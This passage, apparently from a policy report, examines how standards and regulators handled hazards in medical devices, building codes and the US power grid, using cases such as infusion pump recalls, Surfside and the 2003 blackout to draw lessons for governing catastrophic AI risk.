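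The estimate is also hard to check. If a test produces no failures, the highest plausible failure rate under a common statistical rule is about three divided by the number of trials. To confirm a rate of one death in 100 million programmings, the company would need 300 million programmings without a death, which would take all the pumps it has sold 30 years. The company therefore has to multiply estimates for each step, and any of them may be wrong. If nurses bypass the dose limit half the time, expected deaths triple, but the risk still counts as acceptable.

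Under ISO 14971, a company that cannot estimate the probability of a harm must list the possible consequences and judge the risk by those. An AI developer would need to do this for most catastrophic outcomes, and it would again be applying criteria it had written itself.

Severity scales usually stop at the death of a patient. A worn key that kills one person would get the same score as a faulty software update that causes overdoses in hundreds of hospitals on the same night. A developer that borrowed such a scale for frontier AI would have to add several levels at the top.

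### Software that the standard assumes will fail

The company's fix for the keypad is software, so it would probably also follow IEC 62304, a standard for developing and maintaining medical software. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in 2006. It sorts software into three safety classes according to the worst harm that a failure could cause:

- Class A: a failure cannot lead to an unacceptable risk.
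- Class B: a failure could lead to an injury, but not a serious one.
- Class C: a failure could lead to death or serious injury.

When a company assigns a class, it must assume that the software will fail, because software does not wear out at a measurable rate as a keypad does. A defect produces the same failure in every copy whenever the same conditions recur. The pump's software would therefore belong in class C, however unlikely the company thinks a failure is. Only a safeguard outside the software, such as a mechanical flow limiter, could justify a lower class.

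This rule is more cautious than the probability estimate in the worked example, and it suits AI systems better. But a higher class mainly requires more work. Class C requires a detailed design for each unit of software, but the standard does not cap the number of defects or specify how much testing is enough.

The IEC amended the standard in 2015, partly to deal with software that predated it. A draft second edition failed to win approval in 2021. In April 2026, Chen still listed the 2006 text with its 2015 amendment as the recognized version, and the FDA's August update did not change it. By the end of 2025, the agency had authorized more than 1,300 devices that use AI.

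### Infusion pumps, 2005 to 2009

From 2005 through 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps, including many injuries and deaths. Manufacturers carried out 87 recalls in that period. Fourteen were Class I, the category for defects that are reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death.

An adverse event report does not prove that the pump was at fault, and nobody knows how many infusions took place, so the reports are not enough to calculate an accident rate. The recalls are stronger evidence because each involved a defect that the company had to correct. The FDA found similar problems across many manufacturers and types of pump, including software errors, confusing screens and broken parts. It attributed many of these problems to poor design and engineering.

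The FDA already recognized ISO 14971 in this period, so having a respected risk management process available was not enough to prevent the pump recalls. The figures don't show how many of the recalled pumps came from companies that had followed the standard well.

In April 2010, the FDA announced a program to make the pumps safer and offered to analyze manufacturers' software before they applied for clearance. Weeks later it ordered Baxter to recall and destroy about 200,000 Colleague pumps. The agency had been pressing the company to fix that model since 1999.

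The FDA also began asking pump manufacturers to include an assurance case in their 510(k) submissions, first in draft guidance in 2010 and then in the final guidance of December 2014. An assurance case is a structured argument that supports a claim, such as "the pump will not deliver a tenfold overdose", with reasoning and test results. Reviewers can challenge a weak step in an argument more easily than one in a table of risk scores. AI safety researchers have proposed the same kind of document for frontier models, usually called a "safety case".

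### Feeding tubes that fit into veins

The second failure involved a much simpler product, the Luer connector. For decades, hospitals used this small tapered connector on intravenous lines, feeding tubes, blood pressure cuffs and spinal needles, so nearly any of them could be connected to any other. In 1972, doctors described in *The Lancet* how milk meant for a patient's stomach had gone into a vein. In 2006 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, reported nine tubing misconnections that had killed eight people and permanently injured the ninth. A 2011 review led by the nurse Debora Simmons found 116 published cases of feeding tubes connected to intravenous lines.

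Training and labels could reduce these mistakes, but a connector that doesn't fit prevents them. A 1996 American standard called for feeding connectors that would not fit intravenous lines, but it was voluntary and many manufacturers didn't follow it. ISO published the general part of its connector series, ISO 80369-1, in 2010. The final international design for feeding tube connectors, ISO 80369-3, came out in 2016, 44 years after the report in *The Lancet*.

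Manufacturers had a coordination problem. Hospitals mix products from different companies, so the first company to change its connector would have sold tubes that didn't fit anyone else's equipment. Companies also feared redesigning their products twice, first for a national rule and then for the international standard. In 2008, California passed a law that would have barred hospitals from using interchangeable connectors starting in 2011. The industry argued that the ISO designs would not be ready, and legislators postponed the deadlines.

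The engineering also took time. The ISO series was meant to keep connectors for six different uses from fitting together, so designers had to check all 15 pairs, allowing for flexible plastic and for a nurse pushing hard.

The FDA preferred to wait for one international design. The 510(k) procedure also made it difficult to reject a new feeding tube for having the same connector as the tubes already on sale. But Section 514(b) lets the agency write a mandatory performance standard of its own, and it had done so in 1997 for a very similar hazard. Children had been electrocuted when someone plugged the wires from their heart or breathing monitors into a live power source, and the FDA required a connector that made this impossible.

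Even after the ISO standard was finished, nothing required hospitals to buy the new tubes. In 2018 the FDA was still writing to hospitals to encourage them to switch.

The tubing case is discouraging for anyone who hopes a committee will deal with catastrophic AI risk in time. Doctors understood the hazard, could count the victims and knew what kind of fix would work, but the fix was delayed because companies waited for each other and the regulator waited for the committee.

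### The 2026 quality rule and the cybersecurity law

Since February 2, 2026, the FDA's main manufacturing regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management at device companies. The standard covers areas such as design reviews, supplier control, complaints and the correction of recurring faults. It replaced most of the FDA's own 1996 rule. ISO 13485 is a process standard, like ISO/IEC 42001, a newer standard for managing AI.

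The change makes ISO 13485, a private standard, binding on most companies that sell devices in the United States. It also lets inspectors see internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which companies could withhold under the old rule. Companies certified to ISO 13485 are still subject to FDA inspection. The regulation cites only the 2016 edition, so the FDA would have to amend it to adopt a later one, which is the usual drawback of incorporation by reference.

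Congress regulated cybersecurity more directly. In December 2022, it added section 524B to the Act. The section covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The manufacturer must submit a plan for how it will find and fix vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale. It must also give the FDA a list of the device's software components and provide security updates, on a regular schedule for ordinary flaws and as soon as possible for critical ones.

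The FDA had recommended much of this in guidance for years, but the statute now lets it refuse a submission that omits the required material. Manufacturers also break the law if they fail to maintain their security processes after sale. Private standards still supply many of the technical methods.

### What the FDA adds to the standards

Premarket review puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, which a standard alone cannot do. But 510(k) review compares a new device with its predecessors, so if a whole generation of pumps or tubes shares a flaw, a new model with the same flaw can look normal.

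Reviewers also depend on test results they did not produce. The FDA accredits some laboratories so that its reviewers can trust their reports with fewer questions. The FDA's *Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA) Annual Report Calendar Year 2025* lists 102 such laboratories, whose test reports appeared in 136 submissions that year, fewer than 1% of the submissions the device center received. The agency audited four of the laboratories. It removed two of them from the program as a result, and the other two audits were still open. Four audits are too few to show how common bad testing is, and the FDA may have picked laboratories it already doubted. But bad testing is a real concern, since the FDA also acted against two Chinese testing firms that year over the integrity of their data.

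Inspections check whether a company's factory matches its documents. The FDA shares some of this work with regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada and Japan through a joint audit program. Fifteen auditing organizations cover more than 7,500 sites under the program, according to the FDA's *CDRH International Harmonization Annual Assessment Fiscal Year 2025*. The auditors have a reason to be lenient because manufacturers pay them, but regulators assess the auditors.

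Incident reporting probably adds the most. Manufacturers must tell the FDA when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Near-misses therefore count, as they did for the boiler insurers. Hospitals must report too, but many problems still go unreported. Without these reports, the FDA could not have seen that infusion pump faults extended across the industry, because each company knew mainly about its own pumps.

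Recalls limit the damage after someone finds a defect. The FDA can order a recall, though companies start most of them voluntarily. Since 2025, the agency has issued early alerts about potentially high-risk recalls for every type of device. Recalls work for hazards that harm a few patients at a time, because the first injuries can lead to a recall that protects later patients. They offer much less protection if the first failure is a catastrophe. The company must also be able to get the product back. Baxter's customers could return their pumps, but a developer that has released an AI model's weights for anyone to download cannot recall the copies.

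## Buildings and the model codes that states adopt

A company can't recall an apartment tower as it would a faulty infusion pump. A flaw in the tower's structure may stay there for decades, so the building's safety depends heavily on the rules in force when the owner applied for a permit. In most of the United States, those rules start as a model code that the state or city has adopted. In many other countries, a government ministry sets the building code, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Building Codes, Standards, and Regulations* (2025).

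Two organizations write the model codes that American states and cities use most. The International Code Council (ICC) publishes 15 of them. They include the International Building Code for larger buildings and the International Residential Code for houses and low townhouses, which make up about 85% of the country's buildings. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes fire codes, the National Electrical Code and the Life Safety Code, which covers exits, alarms and sprinklers.

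### Who proposes and who votes

Anyone can propose a change to an ICC code, and taking part in the hearings is free, according to the International Code Council's *The Code Development Process*. Volunteer committees consider each proposal first. One-third of a committee's members must be public safety officials, and the others can represent producers, users or general interests. The process takes three years. For the 2027 codes, the International Code Council's *Code Development Committees (CDC)* (2026) records these stages:

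1. In 2024, committees held two rounds of hearings on one group of codes, and people could submit revisions between the rounds.
2. In 2025, committees did the same for the other group.
3. In spring 2026, government officials voted on proposals from both groups at a hearing in Hartford, Connecticut.
4. From May 8 to May 22, officials who had not voted in Hartford could vote online.
5. In July, the Council published the combined results.

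The International Code Council's final voters are mostly building officials, along with other public employees who write or enforce health and safety rules, according to *Code Development*, a guide from the National Association of Home Builders. The Council regards this as a consensus process that complies with the 1995 Act, although a majority vote of officials is not general agreement among everyone affected. *CP#28-05*, the Council's rules of procedure, prevents the board from taking the final decision away from these members unless two-thirds of those who respond agree.

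Industry can still influence who votes. A town of up to 50,000 people can have four voting representatives, and any place with more than 150,000 can have 12, according to the Portland Cement Association's *How does one become a voting member of the International Code Council?*. Three small towns can therefore cast as many votes as New York City. The association, a trade group, urges governments to appoint all the representatives they are allowed and asks them to support its agenda for cement and concrete.

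NFPA also revises its main codes every three years, but its voters don't have to be officials. Technical committees write the text, and NFPA's members can overturn a committee's decision at an annual meeting. In 1980, after a committee approved plastic conduit for electrical wiring, makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join NFPA and attend the meeting, where members rejected the plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies broke none of NFPA's rules, but the Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988) that antitrust law applied to their actions.

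### From the model code to the building site

Some states adopt a code for the whole state and require every city to follow it. Elsewhere a city or county may choose a different code, write its own or have none. States and cities also amend the text before they adopt it, so groups that lost a national vote can try again there. The National Association of Home Builders prepares a kit for each new edition, with cost analyses and recommended amendments for its members to use in these debates.

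Once a place has adopted a code, a builder applies for a permit and the local building department reviews the plans. Inspectors then visit during construction, often several times, because they can't see the steel in a slab after the builder pours the concrete. Many places also inspect fire safety features after people move in.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) tracks which hazard-prone jurisdictions have current building codes. In the third quarter of 2025, only 21% did, and they covered 38% of the population, according to the Association of State Floodplain Managers' *2025 Building Code Adoption Tracking Fact Sheets Released* (2025). Earlier that year, FEMA's *Building Code Adoption Tracking* (2025) reported 35% and 55%.

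The drop probably reflects a stricter test, since states did not repeal their codes on that scale in a few months. FEMA's *2023 Building Code Adoption Tracking Overview* (2023) accepted the 2018 edition or later, whereas FEMA's *2025 Building Code Adoption Tracking Overview* (2025) accepts only the 2021 and 2024 editions. Both tests exclude places that weaken the provisions for their own main hazards.

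Outdated building codes increase the cost of natural disasters. FEMA modeled the damage that floods, hurricanes and earthquakes would do to 18.1 million buildings built from 2000 to 2016. About half of them followed more recent codes, which FEMA estimated avoids $1.6 billion in losses a year.

The federal government cannot dictate how strictly a city enforces its code, but federal agencies rely on model codes in several ways:

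- FEMA requires reconstruction that it pays for through its public assistance program to meet the latest codes, according to the International Code Council. It has also set aside $81 million in grants for adopting and enforcing codes.
- The Department of Housing and Urban Development cites several editions of model codes in its rules on accessible housing.
- Medicare requires hospitals and nursing homes to meet NFPA's Life Safety Code. A 2016 rule moved them to the 2012 edition, which was already four years old.

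### The home builders' reserved seats

In 2019, The New York Times' *Secret Deal Helped Housing Industry Stop Tougher Rules on Climate Change* disclosed a written agreement between the Council and NAHB that guaranteed the builders four of the 11 voting seats on two committees. According to Fine Homebuilding's *Critics Claim Agreement Helps Home-Building Industry Block Tougher Energy Codes*, the two organizations first signed the agreement in 2002, and NAHB supported the Council's codes in return for the seats.

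The builders held four of the 11 seats, or 36%, which was slightly more than the third that ANSI's traditional criterion allows a single interest on a safety committee and two votes short of a majority. The Council had reason to want their support, because builders can lobby for or against its codes in every state and NFPA was bringing out a rival building code at the time. Green Building Advisor reported that Ron Jones, a former NAHB board member, said the builders "took them hostage" by threatening to promote other codes.

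The Council defended itself by saying that it reserves some committee seats for industries that use the codes. It could also point out that public officials cast the final vote, but at the time those officials needed a two-thirds majority to pass a change that a committee had rejected, which gave the committees real power. Bill Fay, who led a coalition for stricter energy codes, said the builders were blocking improvements that many government officials wanted. A House committee demanded a copy of the agreement.

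Officials overruled the committees on the 2021 energy code by approving, in an online vote, several changes that had failed at the hearings. NAHB objected. Two later reforms reduced the power of such votes. First, the Council moved the energy code to a process in which private interests share the final vote with officials, ENR reported. No group has reserved seats on that code's committees, but the Council expected its general agreement with NAHB to stand, according to Green Building Advisor.

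The second reform, a "three strikes rule" that NAHB supported, took effect in the cycle for the 2027 codes. A proposal that fails at both committee hearings and again at the public comment hearing no longer goes to the online vote. The rule gives more weight to the committees, most of which include NAHB members, and to officials who can travel to a hearing.

The National Association of Home Builders (NAHB) got the result it wanted on 85% of the proposals that affected home building, according to its *2027 Building Codes Finalized* (2026). That figure is a poor measure of the builders' influence, since everyone else may have agreed with them on many of those proposals. The builders lost on one important safety proposal, so the 2027 codes extend flood-resistant design from the 100-year floodplain to the 500-year floodplain, where the chance of a flood is at least 0.2% in any year. A house with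 a 0.2% annual chance of flooding has about a 6% chance of at least one flood over a 30-year mortgage, compared with about 26% at the older 1% threshold.

### Northridge and the joint that met the code

On January 17, 1994, a magnitude 6.7 earthquake struck the Northridge area of Los Angeles and killed at least 57 people. No modern steel-framed building collapsed. But when engineers removed the fireproofing and wall finishes, they found cracked joints between beams and columns in more than 100 such buildings.

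A steel moment frame resists sideways shaking through the stiffness of its joints. In a strong earthquake, the ends of the beams are meant to bend permanently without breaking, which absorbs energy. The Uniform Building Code, a predecessor of the ICC's code, contained a standard joint for this purpose. The builder welded the beam's top and bottom flanges to the column and bolted the web, the upright plate between the flanges. Engineers could use this joint without testing it.

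Many of the joints cracked at or near the welds before the beams could bend much. The usual weld metal was brittle, and the steel backing bar that welders left in place created a notch where a crack could start. The beams were also often stronger than their nominal grade, so they put more force on the weld before they began to bend.

The code allowed the joint largely because of laboratory tests in the 1960s and 1970s. Engineers later used much larger beams than those tested. In December 1993, a month before the earthquake, Michael Engelhardt and A. S. Husain published erratic results from tests on eight larger joints.

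A careful plan reviewer would have approved these buildings because they had the joint the code prescribed. The error was extending a test result to a size that nobody had tested well. Inferring the safety of a large AI model from experiments on small ones carries a similar risk.

The code writers withdrew the standard joint later in 1994. FEMA then funded a research program that tested full-size joints to destruction and published new design guidelines in 2000. One design in the guidelines trims the beam's flanges a short distance from the column, so that the beam bends there and puts less strain on the weld. The new rules applied to new buildings, and owners of most existing steel frames did not have to replace their joints.

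### The World Trade Center and NIST's role as investigator

The attack on the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001, killed 2,753 people. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal research agency, spent three years investigating why the towers collapsed and published 30 recommendations in 2005.

NIST can investigate a building disaster but cannot change a building code. The National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002 lets it send in a team of experts, who can subpoena evidence. NIST must then promote the adoption of the team's recommendations within the federal government and encourage other bodies to adopt them. Nobody can use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. This may make witnesses more willing to talk, but it also removes one way to pressure owners.

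In practice NIST has to persuade the same committees as everyone else. The first code changes based on its World Trade Center work went into a 2007 supplement to the International Building Code. NIST's *Safer Buildings Are Goal of New Code Changes* reports that the Council approved 23 more in September 2008 for its 2009 codes. According to NIST, the Council approved another 17 in May 2010 for the 2012 codes.

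The two editions made 40 changes in total, but the Council did not necessarily accept all 30 recommendations. One recommendation could lead to several changes, and others concerned emergency response, training or research, which a building code cannot settle. Most of the adopted changes were specific. Building Design+Construction's *NIST WTC recommendations finally adopted in the model building codes* lists an extra exit stairway in buildings taller than 420 feet and an elevator for firefighters in those taller than 120 feet. The changes also required fireproofing to stick to the steel more firmly, about seven times as firmly in the tallest buildings.

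The extra stairway met resistance because it takes up rentable space on every floor. In 2008 the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, joined commercial owners in asking the Council to drop it. The Council kept the requirement but exempted apartment buildings and let other owners install protected evacuation elevators instead.

NIST had less success with its first recommendation. It called for national standards to prevent progressive collapse, in which a local failure spreads through a building, and a standard method for designing against it (NIST 2011). The 2009 code required stronger ties between the structural parts of some high-rise buildings, which fell well short of the recommendation. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) did not publish a standard on progressive collapse until 2023, 18 years after the recommendation.

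Most of NIST's recommendations would help people get out or limit the spread of damage, whatever had started the fire. NIST did not ask designers to make ordinary towers strong enough to survive an airliner's impact. This approach is sensible for rare hazards because a committee does not have to predict the exact event, but the cost of a stairway that a building may never need is harder to justify.

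### Thirteen years from Joplin to the model code

On May 22, 2011, a tornado destroyed about a quarter of Joplin, Missouri, and killed 161 people. It broke the windows of St. John's Regional Medical Center and wrecked its emergency generators, so ventilators stopped working. Tornadoes have killed more Americans than hurricanes and earthquakes combined, according to NIST's *Tornadoes Are Deadly. These New Building Codes Will Save Lives*. Yet the country then had no standard for making ordinary buildings resist them. The chance that a tornado would hit any particular building was tiny.

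NIST sent a team within 48 hours of the tornado and later made 16 recommendations. Marc Levitan, an engineer on the team, then led the ASCE committee that wrote a tornado chapter for ASCE 7, the standard for the loads a building must bear. The model building code cites that standard, so most states would consider the new rules only once they were in both documents.

| Step | Date | Time since the tornado |
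|---|---|---|
| NIST publishes its report and work on the tornado chapter begins | 2014 | About 3 years |
| ASCE publishes the chapter in ASCE 7-22 | December 2021 | 10½ years |
| Florida becomes the first state to enforce it | December 2023 | 12½ years |
| The International Building Code includes it | 2024 edition | About 13 years |
| Most places adopt the 2024 code, at the usual pace | 2029 to 2034 | 18 to 23 years |

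The last row uses Levitan's estimate that most places take five to ten years to adopt a new code. Some of the early delay was justified because NIST had to draw the first national maps of tornado wind speeds for building design, using more than 60 years of records. The maps also account for a building's size, because a tornado is more likely to hit a large building than a small one.

For a new hospital in Dallas with a footprint of a million square feet, the design wind speed rises from 117 to 124 miles per hour. Wind pressure depends on the square of the speed, so this increase alone raises the pressure by about 12%. Tornadoes also pull upward on roofs more strongly than ordinary winds do. Together, these and other effects can at least double the load on some parts of a building.

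The rules have deliberate limits. They apply only to new buildings in the two highest risk categories, which include hospitals, fire stations and schools but not ordinary houses. The design wind speeds correspond to tornadoes up to EF2 on a scale that runs from EF0 to EF5. NIST says that covers about 97% of tornadoes, but the one in Joplin was an EF5. The new rules would still have helped there, since winds in about 70% of the damaged area were no stronger than EF2.

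For the most violent tornadoes, the codes rely on storm shelters, which are small reinforced rooms or buildings. Manufacturers test the walls by firing a wooden plank at them at 100 miles per hour. Tornadoes have hit many hundreds of shelters built to the ICC's standard, and none has failed. The model code has required shelters in some new schools and emergency facilities since 2015. Protecting one room from the worst case is much cheaper than protecting a whole hospital, but people in the building need enough warning to reach it.

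The committee could choose EF2 tornadoes as its limit because it had decades of records of how often stronger ones occur. A committee on catastrophic AI risk would not have comparable records.

### Surfside and the missing reinspection rule

At about 1:20 a.m. on June 24, 2021, most of Champlain Towers South, a 12-story condominium in Surfside, Florida, collapsed and killed 98 people. The building was 40 years old, and no storm or explosion preceded the collapse. NIST (2026) published its technical findings five years later.

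The collapse began about three weeks earlier under the pool deck, a concrete slab on columns above the garage. The slab cracked around one column and lost its support there, a failure that engineers call punching shear because the column seems to punch through the slab. A second connection failed about two weeks later. Neighboring columns took on the extra load until they failed too. The falling deck then damaged two joints at the base of the tower, and the collapse spread upward and sideways from there.

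NIST hired a design firm to check the original plans against the codes of the time. In some places the design provided less than half the strength the code required, according to NIST's *Video Transcript* (2026). The builders weakened the structure further by placing the upper reinforcing bars about two inches below the surface, although the drawings specified three-quarters of an inch. They also ran too few bars over the columns. No surviving records show whether inspectors noticed.

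Later work on the building added weight to the deck, and corrosion weakened the steel. NIST also found some limitations in the codes of the time, but its evidence points mainly to poor compliance. Plan review and inspections should have caught these errors in about 1980. The building then stood for 40 years with very little safety margin.

In early June people noticed that a planter on the deck had cracked and a gate had jammed. About a week before the collapse, the gate jammed again and water began running down a garage column. In 2018 an engineer had reported major structural damage to the concrete below the pool deck, and the owners had been arguing about the cost of repairs.

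Miami-Dade County was unusual in requiring an inspection when a building reached 40 years, and Champlain Towers South was going through that process when it collapsed. Neither federal law nor the law in most states requires owners of private apartment buildings to have the structure reinspected. A factory boiler, by contrast, may be inspected every year.

A 2022 Florida law requires condominiums with three or more stories to be inspected when they are 30 years old and every ten years after that. Some coastal buildings have to start at 25 years. These inspections would help to find corrosion, but they might miss a weak original design, because an inspector who looks at a sound concrete surface cannot tell how much steel is inside. NIST needed a full check of the drawings, and it measured pieces of the slab after the collapse.

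NIST has not yet issued its recommendations and still plans a draft report, then a final one, the Miami Herald reported in June. The ICC has already settled its 2027 codes, so the next full edition that could include any recommendations is the 2030 edition, nine years after the collapse.

### Why older buildings keep their old rules

After Northridge, the World Trade Center attack and Joplin, code writers improved the rules for future buildings and left most existing ones as they were. The law Florida passed after Surfside applies to existing condominiums, but it requires owners to have them inspected, not to bring them up to the current code. The ICC's code for existing buildings mainly applies when an owner repairs, alters or extends a building or changes its use, so an owner who does none of these can usually keep a building that would be illegal to build today.

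Because existing buildings are exempt, a new code takes effect slowly. If a city replaces 1% of its buildings each year, about 80% will still be older than the code twenty years after the city adopts it. Legislators accept this because retrofits are expensive and disruptive, and because most owners followed the rules that applied when they built. Builders can also pass the cost of a new rule on to future buyers, who aren't at the hearing.

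Fire codes are the main exception, since an owner can add sprinklers or alarms without rebuilding the frame. In February 2003, a fire at the Station nightclub in Rhode Island killed 100 people. Within six months, NFPA amended its Life Safety Code to require sprinklers in all new nightclubs and in existing ones that hold more than 100 people. It used its procedure for urgent amendments instead of waiting for the next edition, but states still had to adopt the change.

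Retrofitting a structure takes much longer. The Northridge earthquake killed 16 people in one apartment complex, where the upper floors fell onto a weak ground floor used partly for parking. In 2015, 21 years later, Los Angeles ordered the owners of about 13,500 similar wooden buildings to strengthen them. It gave the owners of older concrete buildings 25 years to do the same, so some of that work may not be finished until the 2040s.

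## The power grid before and after its rules became mandatory

A new building code leaves most existing buildings alone, but rules for the power grid have to cover equipment already in use, because one company's mistake can black out another company's customers within minutes. The grid's history is also close to a before-and-after experiment. For almost 40 years, American utilities followed reliability rules that the industry wrote for itself and nobody could enforce. The industry still writes the rules, but since June 2007 a company that breaks one can be fined more than $1 million a day.

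### The voluntary years

In November 1965, a blackout cut power to about 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. The industry responded in 1968 by founding what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). This private body sets rules for the bulk power system, the large power plants and high-voltage lines that serve whole regions. To get companies to comply, it relied on "reciprocity, peer pressure and the mutual self-interest" of those involved, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

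NERC's central rule was the N-1 criterion, short for "normal system minus one element". Operators had to run the grid so that it could survive the loss of its most important generator or line at any moment. After a loss, they had 30 minutes to prepare for the next one. Suppose three identical lines, each able to carry 1,000 megawatts (MW), bring power to a city. Operators may send 2,000 MW over them in total, because two lines could carry that if the third failed. Once a line fails, the limit falls to 1,000 MW, and operators have half an hour to find other power or disconnect customers.

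This margin, like the extra stairways in tall buildings, helps no matter what has gone wrong. It protects less when one cause, such as a heat wave or a neglected forest, disables several parts in quick succession.

By the late 1990s, many people in the industry doubted that peer pressure was enough. Utilities that had once owned everything from the power plant to the meter were splitting into separate companies, some of which competed with each other. Legislators drafted bills for mandatory standards as early as 1998, and NERC supported the idea, but Congress had not passed one by the summer of 2003.

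### August 14, 2003

The blackout began in the territory of FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, on a hot but unexceptional afternoon:

- 1:31 p.m.: A generator near Cleveland shut down while its operator was trying to get more voltage support from it. The grid could still survive any single further loss.
- 2:14 p.m.: The alarm system in FirstEnergy's control room failed, and the operators didn't notice.
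- 3:05 p.m.: A high-voltage line touched an overgrown tree and switched off. Trees took out two more lines by 3:41.
- 3:39 p.m.: Smaller lines, now carrying extra power, began to fail.
- 4:06 p.m.: An overloaded line that linked eastern and northern Ohio switched off. Within about six minutes, the Northeast had broken up into separate electrical islands, many of them dark.

The regional coordinator, MISO, should have warned FirstEnergy. But an analyst there had turned off the automatic trigger for a monitoring program while fixing an error, then forgot to turn it back on and went to lunch. MISO got the program fully working again only two minutes before the cascade began.

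At about 3:46, operators might still have stopped the blackout by cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of the load on FirstEnergy's Ohio system, but nobody did. The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the US cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

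NERC identified seven violations of its voluntary rules. FirstEnergy committed four:

- It did not return its system to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing the first line.
- It did not tell its neighbors about the emergency.
- It did not use its software to check what another failure would do.
- Its monitoring equipment did not alert operators to important changes.

MISO committed two of the other violations by failing to notify other coordinators of the problem and by relying on outdated data. In the seventh, MISO and PJM, the neighboring coordinator, had no joint procedure for handling problems near their shared border.

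None of the seven violations was about trees, because NERC's standards had no specific requirements for trimming them. Forcing FirstEnergy to follow those standards would therefore not have kept branches off the lines. It might still have prevented the blackout, because a company that took the 30-minute rule seriously would have been shedding load or rerouting power well before 3:46.

The task force found that several standards were too vague for anyone to measure compliance, and it attributed this at least as much to the companies that drafted and voted on them as to NERC. It also found that auditors did not visit often enough and that a company that failed an audit did not have to fix anything. Its first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory, with substantial penalties.

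### What section 215 changed

Congress did so in August 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. Under the law, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certifies one organization to write and enforce reliability standards. FERC chose NERC in 2006. In March 2007, it approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had submitted and ordered improvements to 56 of those 83. The approved standards became binding in June 2007.

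NERC is now a self-regulatory organization, a private body that makes and enforces rules for its own industry. It operates under a federal supervisor, FERC, as similar bodies do in the US securities industry. Industry experts draft a standard, companies vote on it, and NERC's independent board adopts it. FERC can then approve the standard or send it back. FERC can also order NERC to produce a standard on a specific problem, but it cannot write the standard itself. It must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but not to its views on competition.

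The voting rule is more elaborate than a simple majority. Voters belong to ten segments, such as transmission owners, generators and small customers. At least 75% of the ballot pool must respond. A segment with ten or more yes and no votes then has a weight of one, and a smaller segment has a tenth for each vote. If *w* is a segment's weight:

Approval = sum of (*w* × the segment's share of yes votes) / sum of *w*

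The standard passes if approval reaches two-thirds. In one ballot on a version of the physical security standard, 283 of 337 members responded, according to NERC's *CIP-014-3 Ballot Result Summary*. The weights totaled 6.4 and the weighted yes votes 3.888, so approval was 60.75% and the proposal failed. The weighting keeps the largest groups from outvoting the others, but it doesn't ensure that customers vote. Large and small electricity customers each have their own segment, but together they cast only one of the 255 yes and no votes.

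NERC or FERC can fine violators up to $1,584,648 per violation per day, according to FERC's penalty table in the Federal Register. That figure dates from 2025, and federal agencies are keeping their 2025 penalty levels in 2026 because there was no cost-of-living adjustment, as the Federal Maritime Commission (2026) explained for its own fines.

Actual penalties have been modest for companies of this size. Florida Power & Light paid $25 million over a 2008 blackout, and in 2019 NERC fined a utility it did not name $10 million for 127 violations of security standards. By law, a penalty must be reasonably related to the seriousness of the violation and take into account the company's efforts to fix it.

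The law also has gaps. It excludes local distribution lines, and neither NERC nor FERC can order anyone to build a power plant or a transmission line.

### How long three standards took

The new system has had to deal with several hazards that the 2003 rules barely covered. The time it needed varied enormously:

| Hazard | Event that exposed it | FERC approves a mandatory standard | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
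| Extreme cold | Texas freeze, February 2011 | August 2021 | 10½ years |
| Solar storms | Quebec blackout, March 1989 | June 2014 (procedures), September 2016 (equipment) | 25 and 27½ years |
| Physical attack | Metcalf shooting, April 2013 | November 2014 | 19 months |

Some of the delay on solar storms came before section 215 existed. The delay on cold weather came entirely under the mandatory system.

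### Cold weather and the Texas blackout

In February 2011, cold weather disabled or limited 210 generating units on the main Texas grid, and operators cut power to 3.2 million customers in rotating outages. Staff from FERC and NERC investigated and recommended that plant owners protect their equipment from freezing. They noted that Texas regulators had given similar advice after a 1989 freeze and that many owners had not followed it.

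NERC turned the 2011 advice into a guideline, which was also voluntary. After another cold spell in January 2018, federal and NERC staff called for a mandatory standard. A NERC team was still working on one when a much worse freeze reached Texas in February 2021.

Operators there had to cut up to 20,000 MW of demand, and more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some for days. The Texas grid came within about four and a half minutes of a complete collapse, which could have taken weeks to repair. State health officials attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them to the cold. That figure includes some deaths unrelated to the blackout, such as those from road accidents, but it may omit people whose chronic illnesses became fatal without heat or power.

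The federal inquiry found that frozen equipment caused 44% of the unplanned generator outages across Texas and neighboring states. In about four-fifths of those failures, the temperature was still above the minimum the plant was supposed to withstand. Fuel problems, mainly with natural gas, caused another 31%. NERC's standards can do little about these fuel problems because section 215 does not cover gas wells and pipelines.

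FERC approved the first cold weather standards six months after the blackout, and they took effect in April 2023. In February 2024, it approved revised rules on emergency operations and on planning for extreme cold, according to the Troutman Energy Report's *NERC News*. FERC had also approved a separate standard for power plants in 2023, but ordered NERC to tighten it. It then approved the next version and again ordered NERC to tighten it. The third version took effect in October 2025.

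The plant standard's benchmark is the temperature that a site has fallen below in only 0.2% of winter hours since 2000. An average of about four hours per winter are colder than that, and they come mostly in a few severe storms, when a region most needs its power plants. An owner can also declare that a technical or commercial constraint prevents it from adding some protection. This exemption was one of FERC's main complaints about the early versions.

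Texas itself moved faster. In June 2021, its legislature required power plants to prepare for winter, and the state's first rule applied to the following winter. NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) includes minutes from February in which NERC's president congratulated the industry on its improved performance during severe cold and ice that affected two-thirds of the continent. NERC has an interest in that conclusion, but operators also got through the Arctic cold of January 2025 without ordering blackouts.

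### Planning for a storm that few operators have seen

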